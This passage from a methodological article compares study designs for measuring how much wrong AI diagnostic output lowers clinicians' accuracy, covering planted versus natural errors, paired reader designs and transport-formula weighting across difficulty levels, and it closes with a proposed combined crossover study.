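Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) chose their cases more carefully in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They excluded chest X-rays on which fluid around the lungs was too obvious or too faint to judge, and attached wrong advice to six of the remaining 24. But every participant saw wrong advice on the same six, so the researchers had to adjust for difficulty statistically. Rotating the wrong advice across all 24 would have made the adjustment unnecessary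 without making the errors less believable. The result would apply only to moderately difficult X-rays, but that is a smaller drawback than not knowing whether difficulty had produced it.

Investigators who want natural errors can take cases that a real AI got wrong, show some readers its actual output and show others a corrected version. If Jabbour and colleagues had given a third group of clinicians corrected predictions, their experiment would have had all three versions of the same cases, with errors that a real model had made.

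Even believable planted errors may fall on different cases from the AI's own errors. In the invented study from the first section, the AI was wrong on 4 of the 80 easy cases and 8 of the 20 hard ones. Suppose wrong output lowers accuracy by 25 points on easy cases and 15 on hard ones. Errors planted at random across all 100 cases would lower accuracy by an average of 23 points, but the AI's own errors would lower it by only 18. Investigators can correct for this by measuring the loss separately for easy and hard cases, then weighting each loss by that group's share of the AI's own errors.

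### Readers who notice the errors

If an AI tool is wrong too often, readers may stop trusting it, and the experiment would then underestimate how much they defer to a reliable tool. For this reason, both the trauma simulation and the chest X-ray study limited wrong advice to a quarter of the total. Han, Ouyang and colleagues thought that an even split between right and wrong advice could lead participants to treat it as unreliable by default.

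Trust may be more robust than that. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 health professionals, most of them nurses, each saw 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong. After every decision, they learned whether the recommendation had been correct. Trust fell by 0.027 points per vignette on a seven-point scale, or about half a point from first to last. It fell in only one of the two sets of vignettes. Participants still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

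Participants never gave their own diagnoses, so that acceptance rate does not measure deference. The trust ratings are also hard to interpret because each set had a fixed order, which tied a vignette's position to its content. Later vignettes may have had less convincing recommendations. The study is therefore weak evidence that frequent errors do little damage to trust, but it suggests that readers do not quickly abandon a tool that is wrong half the time.

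A reader who catches one error may lose trust in the tool and ignore even correct advice on the next case, which lowers the measured benefit of right output. Randomizing case order spreads this effect evenly but does not remove it. Investigators can check for it by comparing readers' responses before and after their first wrong output. The earlier readings are probably closer to how clinicians respond to a tool that rarely fails, though there will be few of them.

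### From vignettes to patients

A vignette gives clinicians facts they would otherwise have to look for. The respiratory failure cases came with the history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. On a ward, a doctor who accepts a wrong prediction of pneumonia might never order the test that would reveal heart failure. Clinicians in the vignette study already had the result, so the study could not detect that kind of deference. It could detect deference only in clinicians who read the case information less carefully or gave it less weight.

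Clinicians on a ward can also recover from a mistake by repeating an examination, asking a colleague, or changing the treatment when the patient fails to improve. A wrong answer in a vignette is final, so the loss of accuracy in these experiments could be larger or smaller than the loss in practice.

It is difficult to test directly whether doctors defer to wrong AI output, because investigators cannot ethically give them deliberately wrong advice about real patients. Investigators can instead randomly show or withhold a working system's output, as the Seoul skin trial did. If they also record the withheld output, they can compare the patients the AI got wrong in each group. Such a study would need many patients, because a good system is seldom wrong.

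## Which question each design answers

A hospital choosing diagnostic software needs to know how much the software's own errors will reduce readers' accuracy. A study can measure this by having readers interpret the cases the software gets wrong, both with and without its output. The result depends on which cases those are, so it can change with a new software version even if readers behave exactly as before. A manufacturer deciding when to withhold the output needs to know how much a wrong output would reduce accuracy on a given kind of case, such as a faint fracture. A study can measure this by randomly assigning wrong output to cases, provided that readers also interpret those cases without any output.

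### Six designs compared

| Design | Comparison | What it identifies | Main assumption | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aided readings only | AI-wrong with AI-right cases, all aided | Difficulty gap, benefit and harm combined | To read the gap as harm: both sets are equally hard and right output does not help | Overstates harm if AI errors fall mainly on hard cases |
| Separate unaided readers | Aided readers with other, unaided readers on the same AI-wrong cases | Effect of the system's natural errors | Both groups are equally skilled and equally ready to report disease | Either direction |
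| Paired readings | Each reader with and without AI on the same AI-wrong cases | Effect of the system's natural errors | Only the AI output changes between readings | If unaided readings come first, practice hides harm and growing caution exaggerates losses on missed disease |
| Difficulty matching | AI-wrong with AI-right cases of equal difficulty, all aided | Benefit of right output plus harm of wrong output | The difficulty score is accurate and covers every relevant difference | Overstates harm, because the gap contains the benefit too |
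| Planted errors on fixed cases | Chosen cases with wrong output and with none | Effect of wrong output on those cases | Lucky unaided readings did not guide the choice of cases | Either direction for other cases; without unaided readings, difficulty also distorts the result |
| Random assignment | The same cases with right and with wrong output | Benefit plus harm, or harm alone if there are unaided readings | Readers treat planted errors like natural ones | Overstates harm without unaided readings; understates it if errors are implausible or too frequent |

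*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* calls the design with separate unaided readers "unpaired-reader, paired-case" and the one with paired readings of every case "fully crossed".

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) shows how aided readings alone can mislead. In a trip-planning experiment with 258 participants, accuracy after wrong AI advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task and was strongly related to the task's complexity. But participants had also answered before seeing the advice, and their average accuracy on the same trials was 47% before and 46% after, so the advice had done little harm. Once Liu adjusted for the initial answers, the relationship with complexity was no longer statistically significant.

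In some paired studies, readers see the AI output immediately after giving their unaided answer. The FDA guidance warns that readers may report too little in the unaided reading, which makes the software look more helpful than it is. On cancers that the AI misses, this underreporting would lower the unaided baseline and hide some of the harm. The FDA suggests withholding AI output from a random fraction of cases and telling readers which ones only after they have answered unaided.

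Randomized experiments do not always include unaided readings. The experiment in *Do as AI say* randomly assigned each participant six chest X-ray cases with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice, but none without advice.

### What a system's own errors cost

The crossover study in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* shows how much unaided readings can change the interpretation of natural errors. The AI prediction was wrong in 120 aided readings, and the pathologists' diagnosis matched it in 93 of them (78%). In 81 of those 93, the unaided diagnosis was also wrong, so the match rate alone is a poor measure of deference. Only 12 diagnoses, or 10% of the 120, went from right without AI to wrong with it.

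Those 12 changes are few partly because the pathologists had few right answers to lose. Unaided, they had been right in these 12 readings and in at most the 27 that did not match the AI, so at most 39 in total. They therefore gave up at least 31% of their right answers (12 of 39), although some of these changes may have happened without the AI.

Investigators can also record the AI output without showing it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, did this with 13 family doctors and 260 simulated consultations. An AI assistant displayed its suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations and generated them in the background in the other 120. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 56% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and 39%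 if it was hidden, after adjustment. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −3 to 37). Most of the agreement with visible errors would probably have occurred even if the doctors had not seen them.

The comparison is imperfect because the assistant's suggestions depended on the doctor's live conversation with the patient. The consultations with wrong suggestions may therefore have differed in difficulty between the two conditions, even though they made up a similar share of consultations in each (36% and 39%).

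The total harm from wrong advice in a hospital also depends on how often the system is wrong. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets of human decisions, four of them medical. Their estimates imply that AI advice lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when it was wrong and raised it by 5 or 6 when it was right. The AI was right 77% of the time, so its wrong advice lowered overall accuracy by about 1 point and its correct advice raised it by about 4.

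### Why 18 points and 27 points can both be right

Suppose wrong output has the following effects in an invented set of easy and hard cases:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 90% | 40% |
| Accuracy with wrong output | 60% | 25% |
| Loss in points | 30 | 15 |
| Share of correct readings lost | 33% | 38% |

If 80% of the system's natural errors fall on hard cases, their average cost is

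0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 15 = 18 points

Now suppose an experimenter plants errors on the same kinds of case, but only 20% of them on hard ones. The average loss is

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 27 points

The readers are equally susceptible in both calculations. The 27-point loss is correct for the experiment, but it would overstate the loss caused by this system's errors by half.

As in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, whether readers defer more on easy or hard cases depends on the measure. Wrong output reduces accuracy more on easy cases when the loss is measured in percentage points or odds, but slightly more on hard cases when it is measured as a share of correct readings. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) makes the same point about clinical trials, where which patient characteristics alter a treatment's effect can depend on whether the effect is measured as a difference or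 a ratio.

A measure that varies little with difficulty is easier to apply to other cases. The planted errors removed 27 of every 80 correct readings, or 34%. Unaided accuracy on the natural errors is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50%, and losing 34% of that would lower accuracy by 17 points, close to the true 18. This estimate works here only because the share lost is similar on easy and hard cases.

### When the share lost counts overturned decisions

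It is tempting to interpret the 38% as the share of correct decisions that the AI overturned. But a loss of accuracy is a net figure:

loss = readings changed from right to wrong − readings changed from wrong to right

On the hard cases, accuracy fell from 40% to 25%. With wrong output, readers might have abandoned 15 correct readings in every 100 cases and corrected no errors, which would mean they gave up 38% of their correct readings. They might also have abandoned 20 and corrected 5 errors, which would mean they gave up half. The 38% figure therefore assumes that wrong output never leads a reader to correct an error.

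McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, use the term monotonicity for the general form of this assumption, that a recommendation can move a decision towards the recommended option but never away from it. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, wrong AI output could then turn right answers into wrong ones, but not the reverse.

Two of the experiments that Liu reanalysed allow a rough check. In one, 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin cases before and after seeing AI advice. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9%, a net loss of 14% of their correct answers. The average participant abandoned 15% of their correct answers, so the wrong advice can only have corrected very few mistakes. In the other, a similar experiment with art, the net loss was 34% and the average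 participant abandoned 33%.

The assumption is less secure when readers change their answers for other reasons. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, 46 initially correct diagnoses became wrong after clinicians received AI support. In 33 of these, the initial diagnosis had matched the AI's, so the clinicians changed their answers even though the AI was correct.

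Wrong advice might even help by making a doctor think again. *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question* tested human suggestions instead of AI output. On one of its six cases, 11 of 15 doctors were right after an incorrect suggestion, compared with 4 of 13 without one. With so few doctors, the difference may well be due to chance, but it is a reason to count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong.

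### Applying planted-error results to a real system

An investigator who knows the loss at each level of difficulty can predict the cost of a particular system's errors:

predicted loss = sum over difficulty levels of [share of natural errors at that level × loss from wrong output at that level]

In the 18-point calculation, for example, only the shares depend on the system, so a new software version does not require a new experiment with aided readers. The investigator can instead run the new version on representative cases and measure the difficulty of the ones it gets wrong.

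Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this kind of calculation a transport formula. In their example, they apply the results of a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. They weight the effect in each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

The formula works only under certain conditions. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three for studies of medicines. Investigators must measure everything that alters the treatment's effect and differs between the two populations. The original study must include every relevant kind of patient, and the treatment must be the same in both settings.

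Measured difficulty may not satisfy the first condition. Pearl and Bareinboim warn that weighting can fail when the measured characteristic is only a proxy for the one that matters. Suppose half of the hard cases in the example are cancers that readers overlook, and half are cancers that they notice but misjudge. Wrong output lowers readers' performance by 5 points on the overlooked cancers and 25 on the misjudged ones, so the average reduction from errors planted at random on hard cases is 15 points. If 80% of the system's own errors on hard cases are on overlooked cancers, the average reduction from those errors is only 9 points. The true reduction across all the system's errors is then 13 points instead of the predicted 18.

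Investigators may know how the planted errors divide between overlooked and misjudged cancers but not how the natural errors do. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same problem in clinical trials. A simple sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation for every possible mix. Here the predicted loss would range from 10 points, if all the hard natural errors were overlooked cancers, to 26, if all were misjudged ones.

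The second condition requires planted errors at every level of difficulty where the system makes natural ones. An experiment limited to moderately difficult X-rays cannot predict the loss on very faint abnormalities without further assumptions.

The third condition is that planted errors resemble natural ones in plausibility and displayed confidence. Even identical outputs may affect readers differently if the systems' other outputs differ. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people's response to a recommendation can depend on the whole rule that produces it. For example, a "normal" result may influence readers more if the software seldom reports "normal" than if it does so constantly.

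Readers also learn from a system's mistakes. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, the quality of the AI's advice dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth trial. Participants chose a good move in 70% of the ten trials before the drop, 21% of the five after it, and 33% of the next five, so they had begun to adapt.

Errors on easy cases may damage trust the most. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) predicted this before collecting data, citing earlier experiments in which people thought a model was less accurate if it had failed on an easy task. An experiment that plants many errors on easy cases could therefore make readers sceptical on hard ones too. It would then underestimate the loss on hard cases for a system that seldom makes obvious mistakes.

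### A combined design

A single study can directly measure how much natural errors harm readers' performance and test whether planted errors predict that harm. If the software is wrong on about 10% of cases, an ordinary sample of 240 will contain about 24 natural errors, so the investigators do not need to select cases by the software's performance, a practice the FDA advises against.

Ten readers first interpret all the cases unaided, and the investigators use their results to sort the cases into easy and hard. Twenty different readers then interpret every case once with the AI and once without. They see the AI's actual output on the cases it gets wrong on its own. From the other cases, the investigators randomly draw 12 easy and 12 hard ones separately for each reader and plant an error in the AI output for each case drawn. The remaining output is correct.

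Each reader has two sessions at least four weeks apart. In the first, the reader interprets a random half of the cases with the AI and the other half without it, and in the second the halves switch. According to the FDA guidance, differences between sessions cancel out in this crossover design. Aided and unaided cases belong in separate blocks, in random order, so that readers do not take a missing output as a clue about the case.

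Separate readers are worth recruiting to measure difficulty. Cusacovich and colleagues had only about three unaided consultations per case and used them both to score difficulty and to measure the benefit of the AI. The AI appeared to raise accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lower it by 8 on the easiest, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory.

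If reading every case twice is too much work, investigators can rotate the conditions so that each reader sees a case only once. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) did this with 45 cases and 15 readers. Each reader interpreted three cases unaided and three with each of two AI systems. Each case had only one reader per condition, so the comparison on any single case is imprecise.

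In the full version, the drop from unaided to aided accuracy on the 24 natural errors measures the loss caused by the software's own mistakes. The same comparison on the planted errors gives separate losses for easy and hard cases. The investigators can weight these by the natural errors' mix of difficulty to predict the loss on natural errors. With the accuracies in the example, and if all readings were independent, the standard errors would be about 3 percentage points for the measured loss and 3.5 for the predicted loss. The measured loss would be less certain than that because it depends on only 24 cases.

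If the two results differ by much more than 9 points, chance is an unlikely explanation. A predicted loss of 18 points and a measured loss of 5, for example, would suggest the planted errors were more persuasive than the natural ones, or the natural errors fell on cases where readers were harder to sway for reasons other than difficulty. The planted errors also raise the error rate readers see from 10% to 20%, which might lower their trust in the software. With more readers, the investigators could show some only the software's real output and check whether the natural errors caused a larger loss in that group.
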